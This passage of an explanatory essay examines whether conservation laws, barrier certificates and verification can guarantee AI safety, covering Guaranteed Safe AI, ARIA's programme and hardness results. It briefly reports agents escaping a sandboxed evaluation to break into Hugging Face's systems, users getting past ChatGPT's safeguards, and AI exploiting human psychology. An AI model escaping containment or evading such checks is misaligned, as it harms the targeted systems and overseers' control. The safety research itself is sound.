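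Song and colleagues call their method a least-action principle, but their "action" differs from the one in mechanics. It is the sum of penalties for the observed moves, with larger penalties for moves that raise the potential, and they choose the potentials that minimise it. Because they minimise over possible potentials and not over possible paths, the method gives no quantity that stays constant during a rollout. The potential itself changes as the models move. In the formula task, a search program found a formula for the potential, according to which about 70 per cent of 9,769 frequent moves lowered it and 26 per cent raised it. A low potential also doesn't mean a good answer, because the models often preferred formulas that didn't fit the data better.

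Detailed balance would also be a poor basis for a safety guarantee. It allows the agent to visit high-potential states, only less often. It also requires every move to be reversible, and many of the most serious harms are irreversible. If an agent can delete the only copy of a file and can't restore it, then P(f|g), the probability of returning from the state without the file to the state with it, is zero. The equation can then hold only if the agent spends none of its time, in the long run, in the state where the file exists. Song and colleagues expect their description to break down when states involve too many tool calls or too much interaction with the outside world, as they do for the agents that safety researchers worry about most.

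### Moral gauge theory

Two proposals would base safety on conservation laws of this general kind. *Moral gauge theory*, a 2025 forum post that its author labels speculative, addresses the problem that rewards learned from human ratings may fail in situations unlike the training data. Its proposed solution is modelled on electromagnetism. A "moral field" gives each text a moral value, and an action penalises large differences between the values of texts with similar meanings. Moral frameworks such as utilitarianism act like coordinate systems, and a second field translates between them. In physics, such a change of description is a *gauge transformation*, and only quantities that it leaves unchanged are observable. The author hopes that similar invariants, and their accompanying conservation laws, would hold even in unfamiliar situations.

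For this to work, the AI's behaviour would have to obey the equations derived from the action. The post argues that minimising an action is equivalent to fitting a model to data. That equivalence concerns how we find the field. It doesn't make a trained model obey the field's equations, and nothing in the post represents time during a rollout. A conservation law for the moral field would describe how moral values vary across texts.

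The moral frameworks would also have to differ only in their descriptions. The author admits to not having specified the group of transformations, and suspects that moral frameworks may really disagree. The author replies that a reward without a robust invariant won't generalise and should be thrown out. But an invariant can leave out what we need to know. In electromagnetism, a gauge transformation can rotate the field's phase by 180 degrees, which turns +1 into −1. If one framework gives an act +1 and another gives it −1, the squared size of the field is 1 in both. This invariant shows that the act matters morally, but not whether it is right or wrong.

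Finally, invariance would have to lead to good generalisation. The post cites small transformers that learn modular addition, and a method that stops image classifiers from relying on the background to tell cows from camels. In both examples, people already knew which changes shouldn't affect the answer. Invariance alone doesn't ensure good generalisation, since a reward that gives every text the same value is invariant under any change to the text.

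The post also makes a more modest suggestion, to which these objections don't apply. Texts that mean the same thing should receive similar moral evaluations, so a reward that changes a lot when someone rewords a text is suspect. Developers can test for this sensitivity to wording without an action or a conserved quantity.

### A physical definition of safety

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, by Peter Fagan, starts from the conservation laws of physics, which are known to hold. It extends *Landauer's principle*, which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat, to other conserved quantities such as electric charge and angular momentum. It defines intelligence as the goal-directed work an agent does per unit of information it irreversibly processes. Its safety section is about what limits physics places on intelligent systems, whatever their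 programming.

The conservation laws hold for the agent together with its surroundings. A computer takes in electricity and gives off heat, so the energy inside it can change. The remaining limit on the agent alone is the minimum energy needed to erase information, which is far too small to restrict present computers. At room temperature this minimum, Landauer's limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so a chip that draws one kilowatt could in principle erase about 3.5 × 10²³ bits per second. Even a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and erases 100 bits in each erases less than a millionth of that number.

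A stricter limit on energy or dissipation would make a system safe only if harm required a lot of either. Fagan himself notes that flipping a single bit can trigger a large automated action and that one command can coordinate many machines, which suggests that it doesn't. In such cases, the damage depends on what the computer is connected to rather than how much power it uses.

The word "goal-directed" also weakens the claim of independence from programming. The framework separates useful work from an agent's other effects with a mathematical operation that picks out the part relevant to a goal, and somebody has to specify that goal because it doesn't follow from physics.

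### Why a stationary path is not a bound

A variational principle only compares a path with nearby paths, so a path that leads to disaster can also be stationary. In mechanics and in Vastola's method, the calculation fixes the end point in advance, but a safety engineer wants to know which end points are possible.

We can answer that question with a conserved quantity if its level sets are small enough. The pendulum's energy limits its swing because the motion term ω²/2 can't be negative, so the height term can never exceed E. The quantities conserved through a network's layers have no such term. In the network with one activation per layer, px = −0.068 describes a hyperbola, on which x can be a million if p is small enough. The control Hamiltonian doesn't limit the activations either, because pᵀf can be positive or negative and large activations are compatible with any value of H. To prove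 that the activations stay within a safe range, we would have to study f directly.

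## What must be true before a conserved quantity becomes a safety guarantee?

A frictionless pendulum that starts with energy 0.5 can never reach 90 degrees, because its potential energy there would be 1 and its kinetic energy can't be negative. It will therefore never hit a glass shelf level with the pivot.

### The premises behind the guarantee

The proof is short but depends on six premises. A small change to the pendulum or the shelf can make any one of them false.

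- We know the dynamics. The calculation E′ = 0 uses the equations θ′ = ω and ω′ = −sin θ, and a pendulum with a stretchy rod obeys different ones.
- Nothing outside drives the system. A child who pushes the pendulum once per swing can raise its energy from 0.5 to 1.
- The law holds at every state the system can reach. Suppose a faulty motor switches on only above 50 degrees. In a test with swings of up to 40 degrees the energy would stay perfectly constant, but a pendulum with energy 0.5 swings to 60 degrees and sets off the motor.
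- We know the starting value, or at least a limit on it. A pendulum that starts at its lowest point has an energy below 1 if its speed is below √2, or about 1.41. If we measure a speed of 1 with an error of at most 0.3, the energy is at most 0.845 and the shelf is safe. With an error of up to 0.5, the energy could be 1.125.
- Every unsafe state lies off the level set. If we move the shelf down to 45 degrees, the height term there is only 0.29, and the pendulum hits the shelf while conserving its energy exactly.
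- We can write down the unsafe states. The condition cos θ ≤ 0 describes every position level with the pivot or above it. No such formula exists for "the pendulum must not frighten the cat".

Proving a conservation law shows only that certain equations keep a quantity constant. A safety guarantee also requires showing that the equations describe the real system and that the quantity separates safe states from unsafe ones. The balance laws of training fail the second condition even under ideal gradient flow, because any value of the balance is compatible with any function the network can compute.

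### Why an inequality is enough

The premises are stricter than necessary. With friction, the pendulum's energy is no longer conserved, but the pendulum still stays below 90 degrees because friction can only lower its energy. We don't need to measure how strong the friction is. Instead of the exact dynamics, we can use a set of possible dynamics that includes the real one.

If a motor pushes the pendulum in its direction of motion, the equation becomes ω′ = −sin θ + aω with a positive, and E′ = aω². Energy is no longer conserved and can only rise. With a = 0.1, it doubles in roughly one full swing, and the pendulum soon passes 90 degrees, so the guarantee no longer holds.

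We can restore the guarantee if we know how much energy the motor can add. Suppose it runs on a battery that holds 0.3 units of energy, and let b be the energy left in it. The motor can turn battery energy into motion, perhaps with losses, so E + b never rises. This sum starts at 0.8, and b can't be negative, so E never exceeds 0.8 and the shelf is safe again. To get this result, we had to count the battery as part of the state.

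### Barrier certificates

In 2004 the control theorists Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie put this kind of argument into a general form. Let x be the state of a system that moves according to x′ = f(x, d), where d is a *disturbance*, meaning anything the outside world may do within stated limits. A *barrier certificate* is a function B that meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 at every possible starting state.
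2. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
3. ∇B(x)·f(x, d) ≤ 0 at every state x and for every allowed disturbance d.

The expression in condition 3 is the rate at which B changes, so B never rises. Since B starts at or below zero and is positive in every unsafe state, the system can't reach one. For the pendulum, B = E − 0.75 works for all starting energies up to 0.75, with or without friction. In a common variant, B may rise and fall inside the safe region but must strictly decrease wherever it equals zero, so no trajectory can leave that region.

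A conserved quantity meets condition 3 as an equality, which is more than the condition requires. It doesn't help with the other two conditions, which are about where the starting states and the unsafe states lie. If we are free to choose B, we can begin with the unsafe set and look for a function that fits it. Prajna and Jadbabaie had a computer search among polynomials. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for ARIA's programme of that name, Nora Ammann favours the newer method of training a neural network to serve as the certificate. The search can be long and unreliable as long as a trusted program can check the result, which usually takes much less computation than finding it.

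A version for systems that move at random requires a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and on average doesn't rise from one step to the next. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the starting value of B, so if B starts at 0.01, the chance is at most 1 per cent. Mathematicians call such a function a *supermartingale*. ARIA funds a project at the University of Birmingham on certificates of this type.

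### Inductive invariants

Programmers have used the same idea since the late 1960s, when Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare showed how to prove programs correct. A program runs in separate steps, so the proof must show that a property holds at the start and that every step preserves it. A property that meets both conditions is called an *inductive invariant*.

Suppose an AI agent may spend up to £100. A payment program records the amount spent, s, which starts at 0, and the amount remaining, r, which starts at 100. When the agent asks to buy something at price p, the program pays only if p ≤ r. It then adds p to s and subtracts p from r. We want to prove that s never exceeds 100.

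That property is true, but we can't prove it by looking at one step at a time. The state s = 100, r = 50 satisfies it, and from there a purchase for £50 would lead to s = 150. The program never reaches this state, but the property s ≤ 100 doesn't rule it out. We need the stronger property

s + r = 100 and r ≥ 0.

With s spent and r remaining from a budget of 100, the condition that s + r = 100 and r ≥ 0 holds at the start, and every purchase preserves it, so s can't exceed 100. The sum s + r is conserved, but this limits spending only because r, like the pendulum's kinetic energy, can't be negative.

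The proof covers every sequence of requests, so it holds whether the agent is a careless model or a brilliant and hostile one. But it assumes that the agent has no other way to pay and can't edit r.

### The premises in a language model

Once training stops, the state of a language model in a conversation is the text so far. The developer has the weights, and so knows the model's dynamics more exactly than engineers know those of most machines. Engineers can sometimes use equations for a robot to prove guarantees about its plans and movements, but Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* that simplifying assumptions and missing effects limit the equations' accuracy.

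A model is hard to analyse even when we know its weights. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens, too many to check one at a time. Some proof methods cover many inputs at once, but Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) note in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* that for neural networks these methods often need simplified assumptions or a great deal of computation.

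Random sampling creates a more basic difficulty, because the model's final softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens, the model can continue a prompt with any text, although most texts are extremely improbable. If a quantity computed from the text keeps its value on every possible continuation, it has the same value for a helpful and a harmful answer to the same prompt, so it can't distinguish them. An ordinary barrier certificate also can't exist if even one possible continuation is unsafe.

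One approach is to remove the unsafe continuations. Chiatti and colleagues describe "shield" layers, which give zero probability to outputs that violate a constraint, and algorithms that force a language model's output to fit a given grammar. These guarantees are exact, but they cover only properties that a program can check, such as whether every bracket in a piece of code is matched.

The other way is to accept a small probability of harm and try to bound it with a supermartingale. One candidate that always exists is B, the probability that the model, continuing from the current text, will at some point write something unsafe. Averaged over the possible next tokens, B stays exactly the same. This is true of every language model, safe or dangerous, but it doesn't help because computing B is the original problem. We would need an upper bound on B that is much easier to compute and still small.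 Researchers have not yet found one for a large language model and a serious harm.

Any such bound also needs a definition of "unsafe". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it and the world they live in, and the text contains none of these facts. We could instead forbid advice that the model "believes" to be harmful, but then we would need a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. A measurable stand-in for harm, such as a list of forbidden topics, may work in ordinary use but fail once a capable system optimises against it.

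Users supply the inputs, and some of them want the model to misbehave. Barrier certificates treat their messages as disturbances. It is easy to write that the disturbance d can be any text, but condition 3 must then hold against the strongest possible attack. Testing is weak here because testers may not find that attack. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT's model for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release.

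### The premises in an agent with tools

For an agent that can run commands, send messages and open web pages, the text is only a small part of the state. The state also includes the files on its computer, the accounts it can use and the condition of every machine it can reach. Nobody has a complete record of these, and an engineer who forgets about even one password in an old log file has the starting state wrong.

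The dynamics now include other companies' software, which can change overnight. Any web page the agent reads may contain instructions written by a stranger, so the system is also driven from outside. An early mistake in choosing a tool or reading its output can also lead to further mistakes later in a long task, as Chiatti and colleagues note.

Engineers usually respond by putting the agent in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that is supposed to limit what it can affect. If the agent stays inside, the state is small enough to describe. But a proof that assumes the agent stays inside doesn't cover anything it does after getting out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly isolated cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

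Proving something about the boundary itself is often more promising. In the payment program, for example, the state is two numbers, the unsafe set is s > 100, and the inputs can be arbitrary. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars. Engineers can state formally that the car as a whole must not hit anything, even though nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every image.

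### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is the best-known attempt to turn such arguments into a research programme. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They argue that developers of powerful AI should have to show quantitatively that it is safe, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear power plants do, and that testing can't provide strong enough evidence.

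The proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. The developer may build the AI by any method, and nobody has to understand its inner workings, provided that the verifier can produce this proof or limit.

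Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety each version would provide if it worked. The table shows the lowest- and highest-ranked versions of each part, and the premises from the pendulum example that the part would have to supply.

| Part | Premises it must supply | Bottom of the scale | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | The dynamics, the outside influences and the starting state | No model, only assumptions hidden in the training data | No model needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
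| Safety specification | The unsafe states | None | Everything humans might want, in every context |
| Verifier | The law holds at every reachable state and keeps the system away from the unsafe ones | No quantitative guarantee | A proven bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

The verifier's scale has eleven levels, and Dalrymple and colleagues think only the top three give strong guarantees. Standard tests and automated searches for failures rank lower because nobody knows how much they have missed.

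The world model should include everything that could really happen, but it doesn't have to be exact and may include things that couldn't. For example, it might assume only that friction is never negative. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for each one, which avoids having to predict what any person will do. However, a very wide set includes disasters that no controller could prevent, so no controller can be proved safe.

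A guarantee is easiest to prove when its specification fits on one line. Max Tegmark describes such a case in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. His group took a network that had learned to add numbers, used an automated tool to turn it into Python code, and proved in the verification language Dafny that the code adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers that weren't in the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. He also thinks it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as it is to sell a drug without them. The example shows that a proof can cover something a network has learned, but the proof relied on an exact definition of correct addition, and there is no such definition of doing no harm.

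### Doubts about its reach

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that the world model is possible. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules we could rarely measure the starting conditions well enough to prove strong claims about an AI in the physical world. Dickson says engineers have known about these limits for decades.

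In a reply, Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, wrote that Dickson had described the approach unfairly. The approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can allow harmful outcomes with a small, stated probability. This removes one unreasonable demand, but most of Dickson's objection remains, because we still need to know how wrong the world model might be to prove that the probability of harm is small.

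*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a formula for how errors in the world model weaken a safety proof. If a proof covers n steps and the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, we should expect the system to satisfy its specification with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 1 in 1,000, even a flawless proof covering 1,000 steps gives a lower bound of only about 37 per cent. Raising that bound to 99 per cent over the same number of steps requires an ε of no more than about 1 in 100,000. ε has to be estimated from experience, which is least useful in the unfamiliar situations that worry safety researchers most.

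Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which the verifier accounts for, as in the formula above. This avoids false confidence, but it may leave a guarantee too weak to be useful.

They also argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that they will be accurate enough for a guarantee.

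Their remaining reply is that an AI is a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and a world predictable enough for that must be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, and can choose one whose results are easy to predict. The verifier has to cover every plan the AI might follow, including those with chaotic results. The AI's knowledge of the world may also be in a form nobody can audit.

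In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds is harsher about proposals that involve biology. He says one of them would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since we don't yet know what much of human RNA does. He broadly supports using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. He also expects anyone who built only verified tools to lose out to competitors with generally capable AI.

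*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the position paper's authors, is the main published answer to both critics. It says the approach is meant for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly, because they might be able to model and exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone would build a world model that safely covers human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. The commenter also asked how much valuable work would remain if such systems were used only for tasks with a complete formal definition. These questions matter for any system whose output people read, because a set of possible human reactions wide enough to be safe probably includes people doing whatever the AI tries to get them to do.

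Monitoring a running system is useful even with a safety guarantee, because every guarantee has premises and a monitor can check whether they still hold. Another commenter mistakenly said that monitoring would be pointless if we really had a guarantee, and called the hope of specifying and proving non-trivial safety properties "risible". The position paper's design for a self-driving car includes monitors that check the world model's assumptions on the road. If one fails, they switch to a simpler backup system that needs weaker assumptions and guarantees less.

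### Where the work stands in 2026

ARIA's plans for its £59 million programme have moved towards systems where the premises of a guarantee are easier to meet. The original plan, from early 2024, aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its output first. The programme would have developed its own machine-learning systems.

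David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, stopped that part, which had a budget of £18 million, because commercial models had improved faster than he expected and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). The money went to software tools for writing specifications and checking proofs. By May 2026, Ammann had also concluded that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

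ARIA has since chosen eight projects in this field, which share £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In its call for proposals, ARIA asks for proofs of key security properties "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and it has a separate team attack each verified system to test whether those assumptions hold.

Software suits this kind of proof well because a program's state is a list of bits, its rules are exact, and programmers can define many security failures precisely, such as reading memory that belongs to another program. The obstacle has been the labor required. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) cites seL4, a small operating-system core whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify, or fewer than two lines per person per working day.

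AI models are now reducing the work needed to write such proofs. Ammann reports a 2025 benchmark with more than 12,000 specifications, on which general-purpose models produced code with a valid proof for 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. In 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in the proof language Lean, and proved that compressing and then decompressing a file always returns the original. This is a strong result because it holds for every possible file, but on its own it doesn't cover what happens when the library decompresses a damaged or malicious file that no compressor produced. As Ammann writes, a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and getting those right for a real system remains hard.

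The programme has therefore moved towards the kind of work Hatfield-Dodds supported, but his reservation still applies. Most of these proofs will be about the software around an AI or the software it writes, and few will be about what the AI itself decides to do. ARIA still funds theory on the harder problem, including an Oxford project on formally certifying AI agents in the world.

### What invariants would add

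Ammann's plan already lists barrier functions, which are invariants in the broad sense, among the certificates that the new tools should handle. Such invariants are useful because they replace a question about the whole future with a check on a single step. A tester who has watched an agent for 1,000 steps knows little about step 1,001, but an inductive invariant covers that step too.

A conserved quantity found in a neural network would be useful to the verifier only if it separated safe states from unsafe ones, and there is no general reason to expect this. It would also have to stay exactly constant, or we would need a limit on how far small changes in it can add up.

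The laws of physics can help engineers check the world model. In an electricity grid, the energy that enters must equal the energy that leaves, plus whatever the grid stores or loses as heat. A model that breaks this rule is wrong, and engineers can catch the error before they use the model in a proof. But they can't work out from this rule which states of the grid are dangerous.

The most useful conserved quantities may be ones that engineers design. Suppose the agent with £100 can start copies of itself, and each copy's budget comes out of the budget of the agent that started it. Then

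s + r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … = 100

stays true however many copies there are, where r₁, r₂ and so on are their remaining budgets. A thousand cooperating agents can't spend more than one. The same method works for anything a program can hand over without duplicating it, such as computing time or a limited number of outgoing messages.

Conservation laws don't limit the spread of information, because information can be copied. An agent that sends a password to a copy of itself still has the password, so no total stays constant, and a limit on what one agent knows at the start doesn't limit what a thousand agents will know later. To keep a secret from spreading, an engineer has to prove an inequality instead, which is that the set of agents who know the secret never grows beyond those with permission. That proof has to cover every channel through which the agents could communicate.

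## Why are approximate invariants harder to certify than exact ones?

To prove that a quantity never changes, we have to show that one expression equals zero, which often takes only a few lines of algebra. To prove that it changes by at most 0.001 per step, we have to bound an expression in the worst case over every state the system can reach. Sometimes no known method can do this, however small the change is. Real networks mostly need the second kind of proof, because training takes finite steps, and these cause drift in the quantities that gradient flow conserves exactly.

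### An exact law is an identity

A system x′ = f(x) conserves a quantity h exactly when ∇h·f is zero at every x. If h and f are polynomials, ∇h·f is also a polynomial, and a polynomial is zero everywhere only if all its coefficients are zero. We can therefore test whether h is conserved by expanding ∇h·f, collecting like terms and checking whether every coefficient is zero.

The pendulum's equations contain a sine, but they become polynomial if we treat the sine and cosine of θ as variables in their own right. With s = sin θ and c = cos θ,

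s′ = cω,  c′ = −sω,  ω′ = −s,

and the energy is E = ω²/2 + 1 − c. Its rate of change is

E′ = ω · (−s) − (−sω) = −sω + sω.

The coefficient of sω is −1 + 1 = 0, so E is conserved. This holds for every starting state, and we didn't have to specify a region of states to prove it.

Multiplying out a large polynomial can take too long, since a product of 100 brackets with two terms each can have 2¹⁰⁰ terms. We can instead test the identity at random points. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma says that if a polynomial of degree d is not zero everywhere, and we pick each coordinate at random from M different numbers, the polynomial is zero at the chosen point with probability at most d/M. With d = 50 and M equal to a million, a false law has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing one test, and at most a 1 in 400 million chance of passing two independent tests. This bound doesn't depend on the number of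 variables. The arithmetic must be exact, though, because the test depends on telling zero from nearly zero.

A few random points are enough because a polynomial that is zero throughout a small region is zero everywhere. ReLU networks lack this property because they consist of many linear pieces, and a law can hold on every piece we test but fail on a tiny one we missed. For these networks it is safer to derive the law from a symmetry, as with the balance law.

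### An approximate law is a question about the worst case

If we only want ∇h·f to stay between −δ and δ, comparing coefficients no longer settles the matter. Random testing becomes much weaker as well. Take the polynomial

p = x₁x₂x₃ ⋯ x₅₀,

where every variable lies between 0 and 1. When all the variables equal 1, p equals 1. At a random point it averages about 10⁻¹⁵, and the chance that it exceeds 0.001 is less than 1 in 10²⁵. Suppose p is the rate at which some quantity changes. A single random point will almost certainly show that the quantity isn't exactly conserved, because p isn't zero there. But a billion random points would all support the claim that it changes at a rate below 0.001, and that claim is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

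In this example anyone can see where the maximum is. For polynomials in general, nobody knows an efficient way to find it. To see why, take some whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ and the polynomial

P = (a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ)² + (x₁² − 1)² + … + (xₙ² − 1)².

P is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. It reaches zero only if every x is +1 or −1 and the signed numbers cancel, which means the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Such a split is easy to find for 3, 5 and 8, but there are about 560 trillion ways to split 50 large numbers. A fast method for finding the minimum of any polynomial of degree four would also solve this puzzle, which is *NP-hard*. Nobody knows a method for such problems that stays reasonably fast in every case as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

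It is NP-hard to decide whether a polynomial of degree four ever becomes negative, a result that *NP-hardness of Deciding Convexity of Quartic Polynomials and Related Problems* (2010) attributes to Murty and Kabadi. *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012) proves that, for polynomials whose terms all have degree four, deciding whether the polynomial is positive everywhere except at the origin is hard even if all its coefficients are small. Lowering the degree to three doesn't always make problems easy. *Complexity Aspects of Fundamental Questions in Polynomial Optimization* (2020) gives an efficient way to find local minima of cubic polynomials, but notes that minimising a cubic over the surface of a sphere is intractable.

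Even in a two-layer linear network with squared error, ∇h·f has degree four in the weights, because the gradient of the loss has degree three and the gradient of the balance has degree one. All the terms cancel for the balance law, but for a quantity that is only nearly conserved, some remain and we have to bound them. The hardness results imply that no method can do this quickly for every polynomial, assuming P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. A particular network's polynomial may still have structure that makes it easier to bound.

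### Hardness for ReLU networks

The dynamics may themselves include a neural network, such as one that predicts a machine's next state. Suppose we combine the dynamics and the quantity into one ReLU network whose output is the change in the quantity per step. To certify the approximate law, we must prove that this output stays small for every input in some region.

Each ReLU neuron is either on or off. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network is linear, and linear programming, a standard method, finds its largest output efficiently. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, which is more than 10¹⁵ for 50 neurons. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows that a basic form of the problem is NP-hard with ReLUs, but reduces to linear programming if no neuron applies a nonlinear function.

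Even shallow, ordinary networks can be hard to check. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves NP-hardness for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, under conditions on the weights that practical networks easily meet. Simplifying the input region doesn't help either. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that a similar problem stays hard for every set of inputs that contains an open set, even a small box around one point.

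### Decidable, but at what cost?

A problem can be hard and still be *decidable*, which means that some program always gives the right answer eventually. *Differential Equation Axiomatization* (Platzer and Tan, 2018) presents a proof system that decides both kinds of question for polynomial differential equations.

For equations, they ask whether a system that starts with p(x) = 0 keeps p at zero. This is weaker than asking for a conserved quantity, since p may change when it starts anywhere else. In their running example a point with coordinates u and v moves according to

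u′ = −v + (u/4)(1 − u² − v²),  v′ = u + (v/4)(1 − u² − v²).

Let p = 1 − u² − v², which is zero on a circle of radius 1. Multiplying out gives p′ = −½(u² + v²)p. Points inside the circle (except the centre) spiral outwards, so p isn't conserved. But p′ is a multiple of p, so a point that starts on the circle stays on it. If p′ isn't a multiple of p, the procedure takes further derivatives until the newest one is a combination of p and the earlier ones, with polynomial coefficients. This always happens after finitely many derivatives, because polynomials form a Noetherian ring. The set p = 0 is then invariant exactly when all the earlier derivatives are zero wherever p is zero.

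Inequalities such as p ≤ 0.05 are decidable too, so in this setting exact and approximate laws differ in how much computation they take to check. A conserved quantity takes the least, because its first derivative is zero and the procedure stops at once. An inequality requires determining the signs of polynomials over a region. The standard general method for this can need a number of steps that grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the number of variables. With ten variables, that is already more than 10³⁰⁸.

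Sines and exponentials make certification even harder. *Differential Equation Invariance Axiomatization* (Platzer and Tan, 2019) extended the authors' system to such functions and showed that it still reduces every question about invariance to one of arithmetic. But arithmetic with trigonometric functions is undecidable, so no program can answer all the resulting questions, even with unlimited time. The pendulum's energy avoids this problem only because replacing the sine and cosine with variables turned its conservation law into a polynomial identity.

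### How far verifiers reach in practice

Worst-case theory can understate what verification tools achieve in practice. Developers compare their tools every year in a public competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven submitted tools in July 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

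The best tools pass a whole set of inputs through the network at once and calculate limits on every neuron's value, layer by layer. When the limits are too loose to prove the property, the tools split the problem, for instance into one case where a neuron is on and one where it is off. In the worst case the splitting leads back to 2ⁿ cases, but often a few splits are enough. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 tasks in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182.

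One of these networks, VGG-16, is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the tools check only whether slight changes to one particular picture, in some tasks to a single pixel, can alter its classification. The competition's transformers have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and the designers simplified them further to make them easier to verify. In the language benchmark, a separate model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the tools verify only a classifier with 128 hidden neurons that takes those numbers as input.

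Even narrow properties can take too long to check. Ladner and colleagues describe an attempt to check 60,000 properties of six image classifiers trained to be easier to certify. The verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each property and ran out of time on 5 per cent of them overall, and on 14 per cent for the worst network.

The benchmark closest to certifying an invariant is cersyve. Its tasks are to determine whether a learned safety function keeps a controlled system within a safe set, and the answer must hold over the whole bounded state space, not just near one example. These systems have two to six state variables, whereas a conserved quantity of a small transformer in training would depend on millions.

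The verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner returned one, and the fourth-place tool returned 94.

### Typical drift and worst-case drift

When people can't prove a bound on the drift, they measure it on samples. Suppose a system becomes unsafe once a quantity H has changed by more than 0.05, and in tests H typically changes by 0.001 per step. At that rate the system would be safe for 50 steps, but for only five if it can stay near states where H changes by 0.01 per step.

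To get a reliable number, write the total change as a sum of single steps:

H(xₙ) − H(x₀) = [H(x₁) − H(x₀)] + [H(x₂) − H(x₁)] + … + [H(xₙ) − H(xₙ₋₁)].

If δ is the largest possible change in one step, then

|H(xₙ) − H(x₀)| ≤ nδ.

If a quantity changes by at most δ per step, it changes by at most nδ over n steps. The *certified horizon* is the largest n for which nδ stays within the tolerance. This horizon is unlimited for an exact law, where δ = 0, and finite for any larger δ. Wang (2026), in *When Do Conservation Laws Survive Learned Representations?*, bases a family of certificates on this argument but estimates δ from calibration data. The horizon is therefore reliable only if those data include a state where the quantity changes by nearly the maximum amount.

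The bound also requires δ to cover every state the system could reach during the n steps, which can make the argument circular. The drift is small only in some region, and the system stays in that region only if the drift is small. The pendulum shows how to escape the circle. Give it a motor whose torque u may vary in any way between −0.01 and 0.01. Then

ω′ = −sin θ + u,  E′ = uω.

As before, the pendulum starts with energy 0.5 and can hit the glass shelf, level with its pivot, only if its energy reaches 1. While the energy is below 1, ω²/2 is at most 1, so the speed is at most √2 and E rises at a rate of at most 0.01 × √2 ≈ 0.0141. Gaining 0.5 therefore takes at least 0.5/0.0141 ≈ 35 time units, or about five full swings. The argument needs the speed limit only until the energy reaches 1, and until then the limit follows from the energy being below 1.

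This argument fails if H has unbounded level sets, as the balance of a ReLU neuron does. The state can then move far while H hardly changes, and reach a region where the drift is much larger.

The bound of 35 is cautious because it ignores that the pendulum is slower at first. Accounting for this raises the bound to 41. A motor that always pushes in the direction of motion needs about 68 time units. A motor whose torque changes direction at random once per time unit usually needs thousands, because most of its pushes cancel. The total drift from n independent random errors of equal size typically grows in proportion to √n, not n, so 100 errors produce only about ten times as much drift as one.

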